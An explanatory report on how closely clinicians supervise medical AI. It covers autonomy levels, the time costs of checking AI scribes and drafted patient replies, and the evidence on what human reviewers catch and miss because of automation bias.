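# Limiting AI in Medicine and Other High-Risk Fields Without Constant Human Oversight

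## How closely people supervise medical AI

Medical AI is software that does part of a clinician's work, such as reading scans, estimating which patients will deteriorate, drafting notes, recommending doses and, in a few places, issuing prescriptions. For safety, hospitals usually have a doctor, nurse or pharmacist check the software's output before it affects the patient. That check takes time, and it works only if the person notices the rare errors. Developers, hospitals and regulators are therefore looking for ways to let software handle some cases without a clinician approving each one.

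### One renewal, four arrangements

A patient who has taken the same blood pressure tablet for three years asks for another three months' supply. The clinic could have an AI check the record, find a normal kidney test and suggest renewing, leaving the doctor to decide and write the prescription. The AI could instead prepare the order, so that the doctor only has to read and sign it. With less supervision, the AI could send the renewal straight to the pharmacy, and a doctor could read all of the week's renewals on Friday. Or the doctor could read only one in twenty, plus any that the AI has flagged.

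In case-by-case review, often called a "human in the loop", the AI advises or prepares an order, and a person approves each output before it takes effect. In autonomous operation, the output takes effect without a person approving that particular case, as when the AI sends a prescription renewal itself. This is still autonomous operation if a doctor reads every renewal on Friday, because the patient may have been taking the tablets for days by then. The Friday reading is part of supervisory oversight, or a "human on the loop", in which a person monitors overall performance and steps in on flagged cases. A clinic that lets AI operate autonomously may supervise it closely or hardly at all.

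Utah, which has let an AI system renew prescriptions in a pilot, is trying to define meaningful human review in law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft language that the state posted on 24 November. Under the draft, a review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates each output for the specific patient before it reaches them, and has the authority to change or reject it. Reviewing only a sample of renewals would not qualify, and neither would reviewing all of them after they reach patients. The draft also rules out checks that only confirm the software ran or the form is complete, and arrangements in which the order goes out unless the doctor stops it. The last exclusion would affect ordinary practice the most. A review would not count if the clinician had too many outputs, too little time or too little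 information to judge the output, even if they signed off on it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields, sets similar requirements for oversight in general. It argues that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do it. The researchers warn that people who are responsible but lack that power provide only an illusion of control. They also distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient, from systemic oversight, in which developers watch results across many patients and retrain or redesign the software. Case-by-case review is real-time oversight, while reading a sample of last week's renewals is mostly systemic, because it helps future patients more than the patients in the sample.

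### Levels A0 to A4

The four arrangements fit onto a finer scale. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, propose five levels of clinical autonomy. For the blood pressure patient they might look like this:

| Level | Name | Possible use for the blood pressure patient |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software lists past prescriptions and test results |
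| A1 | Advisory decision support | It recommends renewing |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the order, which goes out only when the doctor approves it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It sends renewals itself, for listed drugs and stable patients |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It manages the patient's blood pressure over months, changing drugs and doses as readings change |

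The steps from A1 to A2 and from A2 to A3 matter more than the others. At A2, the software begins to produce executable orders that can be sent with a click, so Liu and Liu require explicit and informed authorisation of each case before release. They call the line between A2 and A3 the delegation boundary. Beyond it, the software acts without anyone authorising the case at the time.

The level depends on who has the authority to execute the action and whether a person authorises each case. Liu and Liu add three descriptors: how much the output influences the decision, how far ahead the software's actions reach, and how adaptable its scope is. The amount of checking afterwards does not change the level. A clinic that reads every renewal on Friday and a clinic that reads one in twenty are both at A3, although most patients would probably care about the difference.

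Other scales put the decisive line in nearly the same place. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts it at Level 3, where the AI goes from giving advice to carrying out tasks delegated to it. In *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, Level 2 still requires explicit human approval for each consequential external action. *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) reports on a workshop that PHTI, a US health technology institute, held with hospitals, insurers, developers and federal agencies. It applies four levels to blood pressure treatment. At Level 2, the AI recommends a medication change and a clinician must approve it. At Level 3, the AI follows an approved algorithm to tell patients to change their dose, and clinicians intervene only if a safety threshold is crossed.

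Sources differ more over the terms for supervision than over where to draw the line. PHTI uses "semi-autonomous" for its Level 2, in which a clinician approves every change. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) uses the same word for software that alters treatment without mandatory review of each decision. *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) uses "human-on-the-loop supervision" for an agent that prepares packages of work for a clinician to review, which is closer to what most people would call "in the loop". It is therefore safer to check who authorizes the action than to rely on the label.

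Software past the delegation boundary is still rare. PHTI found in February 2026 that most commercial products were at its Levels 1 and 2. Rokach sorted 8,532 AI trials on the registry ClinicalTrials.gov and classified 184 of them, about 2%, as testing AI that acts without review of each decision. Language models did most of the sorting from the registry entries, so the counts are approximate, but most of the 184 trials (125) concern automatic control of blood glucose in people with diabetes.

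### Why the level belongs to an action and not a product

Liu and Liu assign a level to each combination of task and action within a clinic's workflow, rather than to a whole product, because one assistant may summarise the record (A0), recommend a dose (A1), draft the order for it (A2) and send routine renewals on its own (A3). Labelling the whole assistant A3 would suggest that nobody checks the doses, and labelling it A1 would hide the fact that it sends renewals on its own. The workflow matters because a hospital can remove the signature step without changing the model, which moves the same order from A2 to A3.

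*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, also distinguishes between drafting orders for a clinician's approval and placing them autonomously. *AI-GRACE* likewise keeps separate conditions for each action in a mixed workflow. In kidney care, *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* would let an agent monitor laboratory values and spot missing tests automatically. Thresholds based on the task and its risk would determine which other actions need a clinician's confirmation. A robot may move with great independence while a person makes every decision, so *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting four things separately: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow runs without continuous input, and who approves risky actions and remains accountable.

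A hospital with dozens of tools would have to classify a long list of actions, and two assessors might assign different levels to the same action. Liu and Liu leave agreement between assessors, feasibility and the burden of implementation to independent evaluation.

They also treat greater autonomy as optional, and think A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some actions. PHTI's report, by contrast, holds that realising the full value of AI requires progress towards Levels 3 and 4. Which view is right for a given action depends a good deal on the consequences of an error.

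### What makes a field high-risk

A field is high-risk because of the harm its errors can cause, regardless of how often they happen. European law also uses "high-risk" as a legal category that requires human oversight. Medicine is high-risk for three reasons.

Medical AI's errors can be severe or irreversible. Gaube and colleagues give the example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans, which could lead to a missed bleed, a late diagnosis or an unnecessary intervention. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, a second viewpoint by Liu and Liu (2026), sets out four questions about what it calls recoverability: whether anyone can detect the failure, whether anyone can interrupt it, whether clinicians can reverse it or compensate for it, and whether its consequences have a limit. The viewpoint is about physical machines, such as surgical robots and devices that reposition patients,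 but the questions also apply to prescriptions. A wrong tablet is easy to recover from at the pharmacy counter and much harder after a month of doses. Under Liu and Liu's scheme, a system must perform well to be given authority, but it still gets less where its failures would be hard to recover from.

Human approval does not make an action more reversible. An injected drug cannot be taken back out, no matter who approved it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes the two, treating approval as part of how people design the workflow and reversibility as a property of the action. This is why *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends human review before high-consequence or irreversible actions, when it can still prevent harm, rather than a nominal review at the end.

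Medical errors also tend to surface late. A driverless car's failure to brake in time is obvious within seconds, but when software clears a scan that contains a small tumour, the mistake may come to light a year later or not at all. This difference may help explain why glucose control dominates Rokach's 184 trials, since a sensor keeps measuring the insulin's effect and the software can correct itself. Most of the remaining trials involve a similar continuous signal, such as depth of anaesthesia, oxygen saturation or blood pressure. The risk of severe harm alone has not deterred researchers. In one registered trial, an algorithm controls sedation during surgical abortion with no anaesthesiologist involved in dosing decisions, while experienced anaesthesiologists manage dosing for the control group.

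Third, patients usually cannot check the result. A patient whose prescription renewal has gone through has no practical way of knowing whether the software overlooked a worrying kidney test, whereas someone who asks an AI for a route to the station soon finds out whether it was right.

### Sensitivity, specificity and error rate

Suppose 10,000 patients ask to renew a prescription, and renewing would be unsafe for 100 of them. The AI either renews each prescription or holds it for a doctor. These numbers are invented, but routine medical work typically has few dangerous cases among many harmless ones.

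| | AI holds the request | AI renews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe to renew | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe to renew | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of unsafe requests that the AI catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of safe requests that it lets through, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. The error rate is the share of all requests that it gets wrong. Here it misses 10 unsafe requests and blocks 495 safe ones, so the error rate is 505 of 10,000, or about 5%.

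The error rate can be very misleading when dangerous cases are rare. Software that renewed every prescription without checking would be wrong only 100 times in 10,000, an error rate of 1%. That is about a fifth of the error rate of the system in the table, even though the software would catch no unsafe requests. The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. If a doctor reviews the 585 held requests and decides them all correctly, the 495 false alarms take up time and may delay some renewals. But the ten unsafe renewals have already gone out, so the residual error rate after the doctor's review is 0.1%.

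### The dilemma

A clinic could try to catch those ten by having a doctor read every renewal before it goes out. Only about one in 940 of those renewals would be unsafe, and reading them all limits how much time automation can save. If a doctor takes two minutes to renew a prescription and one minute to check the AI's version properly, the AI can save at most half of the doctor's time. A more accurate model would not raise that limit if the doctor still checked every renewal. The limit is tighter for software that acts continually. PHTI concluded that human review of each autonomous action by a mental health chatbot, down to the single message, "is not scalable". The shortage of clinical time also harms patients. PHTI reports that nearly half of US adults have high blood pressure and that only about one in four of them has it under control.

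Zhai proposes keeping the review but making it less work. The agent prepares low-risk, standardised work with its sources attached, and the design deliberately slows the clinician down at high-risk steps. This may reduce the burden of supervision, but a clinician still has to look at everything the agent prepares.

Removing the review removes the ceiling, but also the usual reason for trusting the output. An organisation then needs another justification for letting the ten unsafe renewals through, and evidence that there are ten and not two hundred. *AI-GRACE* sets out three conditions to meet before an organisation lets an agent act: demonstrated technical support, permission under law, contract and the organisation's own policy, and an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk. Meeting one condition doesn't establish the others, so good trial results establish at most the technical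 support. Participants in PHTI's workshop felt strongly that AI should be compared with the care patients get today, because only about half of patients receive the care that guidelines prescribe.

Physicians' organisations mostly want to keep a doctor in every decision. The American Medical Association adopted policy in June 2026 that AI should assist, not decide autonomously, and its chief executive, John Whyte, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop". By contrast, in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA*, the former White House health adviser Zeke Emanuel and others argue that AI alone is likely to do better than physicians at cognitive work such as diagnosis and choosing treatment, whether or not the physicians use AI.

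## How checking uses up the time that automation saves

The time a doctor spends on checking is not the only cost that reduces the saving. Someone also has to run the software, correct its mistakes and monitor the system as a whole. In minutes per case, the net saving is:

S = m − a − q(v + e·w) − F/N

- *m* is the time to do the case by hand
- *a* is the time to run the AI
- *q* is the share of outputs that someone checks
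- *v* is the time per check
- *e* is the share of checked outputs that need correcting
- *w* is the time per correction
- *F/N* is the fixed time spent on monitoring, *F*, spread over *N* cases

The term q(v + e·w) is the average time spent checking and correcting each letter or other output. Suppose a clinic uses AI to write referral letters that take ten minutes by hand. The doctor spends one minute producing each draft and six minutes checking it, and one draft in five needs a correction that takes eight minutes. Monitoring adds half a minute per letter. If the doctor checks every letter, checking and correcting take an average of 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 7.6 minutes, and the clinic saves 10 − 1 − 7.6 − 0.5 = 0.9 minutes per letter. If the doctor checks one letter in ten, the average time spent checking and correcting drops to 0.76 minutes per letter, and the saving rises to 7.7 minutes.

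These numbers are invented, but varying them shows which costs matter most:

| Change to the example | Minutes saved per letter, checking all | Minutes saved per letter, checking one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9 | 7.7 |
| The AI makes no errors (e = 0) | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Twice as many drafts need correcting (e = 0.4) | −0.7 | 7.6 |
| A check takes three minutes (v = 3) | 3.9 | 8.0 |
| The clinic has a tenth as many letters (F/N = 5) | −3.6 | 3.2 |

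Under full checking, eliminating every error would raise the saving only to 2.5 minutes, while halving the time per check would raise it to 3.9. The last row shows a small clinic with the same monitoring duties as a large one. It loses time if it checks everything, and even with light checking it gets less than half of the large clinic's saving.

The formula leaves out the harm from unchecked errors. If unchecked letters need correcting as often as checked ones, checking one in ten lets 18% of all letters go out with something the doctor would have changed. The clinic gains 6.8 minutes per letter, or about 38 minutes for each letter that goes out needing correction. That may be worthwhile if the typical correction fixes a clumsy sentence, but it would be a terrible trade if the typical correction fixes a dose. The calculation also assumes that a doctor who reads every letter catches every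 error, when in practice reviewers miss some.

### AI scribes

Much of the evidence on time comes from AI scribes, which record the conversation between clinician and patient and draft the visit note. The clinician then reviews, edits and signs the note, so *q* is 1, at least officially. Most studies compare the total time clinicians spend on notes with and without the scribe, so the results include at least some of the checking but rarely show how long it took.

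*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 238 outpatient physicians at UCLA. For two months from November 2024, a third had access to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third had access to a rival, Nabla, and a third wrote notes as usual. In the Nabla group, the average time per note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. It also fell in the control group, from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds, so the scribe accounts for only about 23 seconds of the reduction. The DAX group showed no significant change compared with the controls. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the saving in those visits was probably larger than the average. Physicians also reported that the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically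 significant inaccuracies, most commonly omissions or wrong pronouns, which is a good reason to keep checking them.

UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes a second randomised trial, in which 66 practitioners started using a scribe in three waves. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that they spent 0.36 fewer hours a day on documentation. In a third trial, described in *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 clinicians tried two scribes in random order. This design is better suited to comparing the two products than to measuring how much time either saves.

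The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), was not randomised. It compared clinicians at five US academic centres who had adopted a scribe with clinicians there who had not. At four of the centres, clinicians chose whether to adopt one. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026), observers in consulting rooms in Singapore timed nine experienced users, each in one session with the scribe and one without. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (2026), doctors chose which patients to use the scribe for, so part of the saving may reflect that choice.

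| Study | Design and sample | Documentation time |
|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues | Randomised, 238 physicians | About 23 seconds less per note with Nabla than with usual care; no significant change with DAX |
| UW Health trial | Randomised with staggered start, 66 practitioners | About 22 minutes less per day |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Randomised crossover, 160 clinicians | 3.2 minutes less per day with one scribe than with the other |
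| Rotenstein and colleagues | Not randomised, 1,809 adopters and 6,772 others | 16 minutes less per 8 hours of scheduled patient time |
| Tan and colleagues | Not randomised, 9 clinicians and 169 consultations | 4.5 minutes per consultation, against 5.3 without the scribe |
| *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* | Not randomised, about 10,300 encounters | 173 seconds per encounter, against 254 without the scribe; 73 seconds less after adjustment |

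In the studies that report time per patient, the saving is about 20 to 75 seconds. Little of this became extra capacity. The adopters in Rotenstein and colleagues' study saw about one more patient every two weeks, and their work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. Their total time in the electronic record fell by 13 minutes per eight hours, slightly less than the 16 minutes they saved on documentation, so they may have spent some of the saved time on other parts of the record. Clinicians who used the scribe for at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes of documentation, but only 32% of adopters used it that often, and they may be the people it suited best.

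The Singapore study used the most careful measure of clinicians' time. Electronic logs can include time when a note is open but nobody is working on it. Tan and colleagues' observers instead timed everything the clinician did at the computer, including editing the draft and copying it into the patient's record, though they did not time these steps separately. Documentation took 15% less time with the scribe, but total time per patient did not differ significantly (13.2 minutes against 13.7).

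Simulations show much larger savings. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a 2026 study of simulated primary care visits, AI scribes cut documentation time by 69%, although the visits did not become significantly shorter. Simulated patients may be easier to write up than real ones, and clinicians may check the notes less thoroughly because nobody will act on them. A hospital that based its budget on the 69% figure would probably save less time than it planned for.

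### Draft replies to patients

Patients in many health systems can message their doctor, and some record systems now use a language model to draft the reply. These drafts provide better evidence of how long checking takes than scribes do, because the software logs reading and writing separately.

AI-drafted replies to patient messages did not save clinicians time in the first studies. At Stanford, 162 clinicians tried the drafts for five weeks in 2023. They used 20% of them, and the time they spent reading and writing did not change, according to HealthDay's *AI-Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages Are Feasible, Usable* (2024). A 2024 study at UC San Diego compared 52 physicians who had the drafts with 70 who did not. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (2025) reports that access to drafts significantly increased reading time, did not change reply time and made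 the replies longer. The physicians kept the drafts' pleasantries but made substantive edits to the rest.

Later studies help explain where the time goes. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025), a study at a non-English-speaking hospital, clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases. Those who kept more than a tenth of the draft wrote their replies faster than those who started from a blank page or deleted nearly everything. But they spent longer reading before they acted, so the total time in the inbox stayed about the same.

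A draft can also take up time when the clinician does not want it. TechTarget reports on a study in which clinicians who used the drafts responded faster, but drafts also appeared for clinicians who meant to write their own reply. The researchers could not tell for certain whether those clinicians read the drafts, but estimated that reviewing one adds 135% to the time spent on a message. A clinician who reads a draft and then rejects it spends *v* on the check and still spends *m* doing the work by hand.

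AI can save little time on short replies to patients. If a reply takes two minutes to write and checking the draft against the patient's question takes one, a single correction can use up the minute saved. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) covers 35 studies of drafted replies, most of which used simulated or anonymised messages. In the live pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, nearly every draft needed editing, and the time savings were inconsistent. Even so, many clinicians felt less burdened.

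### When a check is quick

A check is quick when the reviewer already knows the answer or can confirm it at a glance. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* (Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled trial, at the eye clinic of Freiburg's university hospital, of a tool that allows such quick checks. As a junior doctor types the conclusion of a discharge letter, the AI suggests the rest of the sentence in grey. The doctor accepts it with a keystroke or keeps typing. Since the doctor has usually just seen the patient and knows what the sentence should say, judging the suggestion takes little effort.

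Over a year, 27 junior doctors wrote 15,615 letters. The 11 who used the AI sped up from 39.5 to 46.7 words per minute, while the 16 who didn't sped up from 41.8 to 44.4. On a 100-word conclusion, that saves the users roughly 23 seconds and the others 8, so perhaps 15 seconds of the users' saving comes from the AI. The users accepted about 31% of the suggestions on average, though the rate varied enormously between doctors.

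Two features of the trial probably make the tool look better than it is. The doctors chose their own group, and 13 of the 16 in the control group had tried the AI and given it up, so the doctors using it were largely those it suited. The timer also stopped whenever a doctor left the text editor, so if a suggestion mentioned a test result and the doctor opened another page to check it, the time on that page did not count.

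Senior doctors still reviewed every letter and sent it back if it needed changes. The average number of review rounds per letter fell from 1.36 to 1.26 among the AI users and from 1.27 to 1.23 among the others, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. So there is no sign that the junior doctors saved time by leaving more mistakes for their seniors, although the trial did not measure how long the reviews took.

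### When a check costs as much as the work

Checking takes a long time when the reviewer has to reread the record to judge the output. A doctor checking an AI summary can confirm the result of a kidney test on 3 March by looking at one line, but may have to search through years of notes to confirm that the patient has never had kidney disease. Omissions take even longer to check for, because nothing in the summary points to what is missing. A doctor who wants to be sure that the summary is complete has to read everything the AI read, so the AI saves little or no time.

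Showing the evidence beside the text should help with the first kind of check. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a system that drafts reports on how well patients with conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure follow their treatment. It places each section of text next to a chart of the relevant data, and the physician edits and approves the whole report on one page. Writing such a report by hand typically takes at least 15 minutes.

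Three physicians rated 24 draft reports on a ten-point scale on which 5 meant as good as their usual practice. The drafts scored 4.86 overall. The physicians changed only about 8% of the content and found one minor safety concern and no critical ones. Yet they rated the time saved at 4.79, which was not significantly different from writing by hand. Since there was little to correct, they must have spent nearly all of their time reading the drafts.

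Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox". They argue that physicians have to verify everything in an AI-drafted report, however good the draft is, because they remain fully liable for it and malpractice insurance often excludes incidents involving AI. On this view, a better model or screen would not save much time unless the law and insurance also changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting physicians concentrate on the sections where the AI's confidence is lowest.

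The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. All three physicians worked under the same liability rules, so there was no comparison group with less to fear from a lawsuit. They may have read everything because they cared about the patients, because the tool was new to them, or because 22 of the 24 cases were labelled urgent or in need of attention. The result on time is also weak, because it comes from the physicians' ratings rather than measured times. One physician rated the tool slower than writing by hand, one rated it the same and one rated it slightly faster.

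Some AI replaces none of the clinician's work, so checking its output only adds time. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reports that when a German hospital introduced software that marks suspicious areas on prostate MRI scans, the time to read a scan rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes. A likely reason is that the radiologists still read the whole scan and also had to consider the software's marks. Software can save reading time when it reduces the number of people who read each scan, as it has in breast screening.

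### Is checking more tiring than writing?

Checking takes mental effort as well as time. A doctor might spend fewer minutes on a note and still find the work harder, because looking for mistakes in a note they didn't write takes sustained concentration. Gong and colleagues use "verification burden" to mean the mental effort of reviewing AI output and reconciling it with one's own judgement. They looked for evidence of it in a meta-analysis of 21 studies, with 2,885 health professionals in seven countries.

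Most of the studies used the NASA Task Load Index, or a version of it, a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task was. AI scribes generally lowered the scores, but the results for decision support were mixed. A tool that predicts sepsis raised scores from 43 to 57 out of 100 among 40 staff in a children's emergency department, while a tool that guides blood transfusion lowered them from 64.5 to 57.1 in a simulation. The German radiologists' scores did not change significantly, even though they took longer per scan.

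Gong and colleagues suggest that verification burden may explain why some of these systems increase workload. They call this a hypothesis because none of the 21 studies measured verification burden with a validated instrument. A sepsis alert might wear staff out because they have to verify it, or because it interrupts them. The meta-analysis therefore does not establish whether AI reduces clinicians' mental load or only moves it from writing to checking. The evidence on imaging and alerts is also very uncertain, with three small studies of each.

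### Work that moves to other people

The formula counts the time of the people who run, check and monitor the AI, but not the work that reaches colleagues later. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* that AI scribes move some documentation work to other people and to later stages of care. For example, a scribe might turn "we could consider a scan" into a definite plan. If the doctor misses this, a secretary may later find that the note mentions a scan nobody ordered, and have to work out what the doctor meant without having been in the room.

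Delay also makes the doctor's own check harder. The draft is ready only after the consultation, so the doctor has to check it against their memory of what the patient said. Preston and colleagues expect this to be especially difficult after several similar consultations, or when the doctor leaves the notes until the end of the day. Their viewpoint paper presents these shifts of work as plausible risks and does not measure how often they happen.

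One form of displaced work, the reading of longer notes, is easier to observe. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a study in which scribes modestly reduced the time clinicians spent on documentation but produced longer notes, which take every later reader more time. If, hypothetically, five people each spend ten more seconds reading a longer note, they lose 50 seconds in total, as much as the scribe saved per consultation in Singapore. Studies that time only the note's author would not measure this extra reading time.

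### Lower strain without much time saved

Clinicians often like these tools even when the tools save little time. In the Stanford pilot of drafted replies, clinicians' task load score fell from 61 to 47, although they spent as long on messages as before. UC San Diego's *Study Reveals AI Enhances Physician Patient Communication* makes a similar point about its own trial and attributes the relief to having an empathetic draft to edit instead of a blank page.

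The evidence is strongest for scribes. At UCLA, burnout scores improved by about 7% compared with the control group for both products, including the one that saved no significant time. In the UW Health trial, the scribe reduced a combined score for exhaustion and disengagement by 0.44 points. Chowdhury and colleagues found lower burnout with both scribes they studied, but little change in work outside scheduled hours. Rebecca Mishuris, a leader of the five-centre study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time saved is unlikely to fully explain the changes in burnout that earlier studies found.

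Patients may also benefit. In Singapore, clinicians looked at the patient for 77% of the consultation with the scribe and 70% without it. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (2026), a study of 14 emergency department sites, found that patients rated their clinicians as better listeners. The next clinician could also read the notes 3.4 hours earlier for patients who were admitted and 6 hours earlier for those who went home. A hospital might reasonably pay for a scribe for these reasons alone.

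The size of the effect on burnout is uncertain. Gong and colleagues pooled three studies of scribes and found that the odds of burnout fell by about half. But most participants in this research were volunteers who adopted the technology early, and the predicted range of effects at a new hospital includes an increase in burnout. Lower reported effort is also ambiguous. Editing a draft may be easier than writing a note, but a clinician who had stopped reading the drafts closely would report less effort too.

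## What human reviewers catch and miss

A doctor who reads every output will still miss some errors and will occasionally change a correct output. Review makes patients safer only if the errors it removes outweigh the ones it adds.

### When review lowers the error rate

Suppose the AI gets a share *e* of cases wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *s* of those errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct outputs. The residual error rate after review is then:

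e(1 − s) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer introduces. Review lowers the error rate only if the total is less than *e*, which simplifies to:

e·s > (1 − e)·f

The two sides are equal when e = f/(s + f). For a reviewer who corrects 60% of errors and wrongly overturns one correct output in 200 (s = 0.6, f = 0.005), this break-even rate is about 0.83%. If the AI errs less often than that, the reviewer makes the results worse. The table applies these invented numbers to 10,000 cases:

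| AI errors before review | Errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (e = 5%) | 300 | 48 | 248 |
| 100 (e = 1%) | 60 | 50 | 90 |
| 50 (e = 0.5%) | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| 10 (e = 0.1%) | 6 | 50 | 54 |

Review cuts 100 errors to about 90, but it raises 50 errors to about 70. The reviewer wrongly overturns nearly the same number of outputs in every row, because nearly all of the 10,000 outputs are correct in each. Even if the AI were perfect, this reviewer would produce about 50 errors.

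The condition counts all errors equally, though some matter far more than others. In the earlier example, the AI marked 9,415 prescriptions for renewal, ten of them unsafe. The same reviewer would stop six of the ten and block about 47 safe renewals, so the number of wrong decisions would rise from 10 to 51. Many clinics would still want the review, because a blocked renewal usually means a phone call and a short wait for the patient, while an unsafe one could damage their kidneys. Review is worthwhile here if preventing one unsafe renewal matters more than avoiding eight needless delays.

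A reviewer who reliably catches the worst errors may therefore be worth having even well below the break-even rate. But a reviewer may not be worth having even well above that rate if overturning a correct output is dangerous, as when a doctor dismisses an accurate warning of bleeding in the brain.

### Why errors get past the reviewer

The table keeps *s* fixed, but reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. If the AI errs in 0.5% of cases, a doctor who checks 40 outputs a day meets about one error a week, and every uneventful day makes careful checking seem less necessary. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, draws a similar lesson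 from aviation, where autopilots failed to eliminate crashes partly because they made crews complacent. If the same happens in clinics, the bottom rows of the table overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch.

Automation bias lowers *s* even when errors are common. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the effects of this bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. In errors of commission, clinicians follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, a doctor might approve an excessive dose that the software recommends. In errors of omission, clinicians fail to act because the AI did not prompt them. For example, a doctor might overlook a drug interaction because no alert appeared.

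In The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the law professor Nicholson Price argues that rushed health systems leave little time for the careful oversight that current rules assume, especially where money is short. This suggests that the clinics with the most to gain from automation may also have the weakest human review.

Clinicians also defer more when an output is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. So reviewers may do the least checking on the outputs that take longest to verify. Having the AI explain its reasoning does not reliably help and sometimes increases trust in a wrong recommendation.

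An omission leaves no trace in a fluent text, and it is hardest to catch when the missing fact is not in the record either. In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) explore this problem in the discharge of newborns from hospital, analysing 64 Reddit threads, most of them from nursing and medical communities. Contributors said that staff and parents build up readiness for discharge over the whole stay. One unit gave parents a checklist at admission and worked through the car seat and feeding milestones with them. A postpartum nurse wrote about explaining to parents several times how newborns regulate their temperature, without persuading them.

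An AI-written discharge summary could report every test correctly and leave out that last fact. A doctor who had never met the parents could not spot the omission by rereading the summary and would have to ask the nurse. Atiku and colleagues call it "oversight asymmetry" when someone has to verify an output but lacks the knowledge, time or authority to do so. They argue that links from the text to its sources help only if the reviewer also has the time and authority to act on what they find.

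The study shows how review could fail, but not how often it does. None of the threads described an AI-assisted neonatal discharge, and the main evidence on checking AI-written documents came from only four.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Experiments give some idea of how large *s* and *f* are. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

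| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Inexperienced radiologists corrected about 20% of the wrong suggestions (*s*) and gave a wrong rating to about 20% of the images with correct suggestions (*f*). At those rates, their review would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong more than half the time. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their review would also break even only if the AI were wrong so often that no hospital should buy it.

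These rates probably exaggerate the harm that review does. Radiologists often differ by one step on the scale, and one step does not always change the patient's care. The AI was also fictitious and was wrong in 30% of the 40 test images. Radiologists who work with a real product for months might learn when to distrust it, or might stop looking for errors that rarely appear.

Evidence from electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, is somewhat more encouraging. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians rejected about three quarters of these readings, a much better rate than the radiologists achieved. But the readings they accepted led to patients receiving unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots in 10% of cases.

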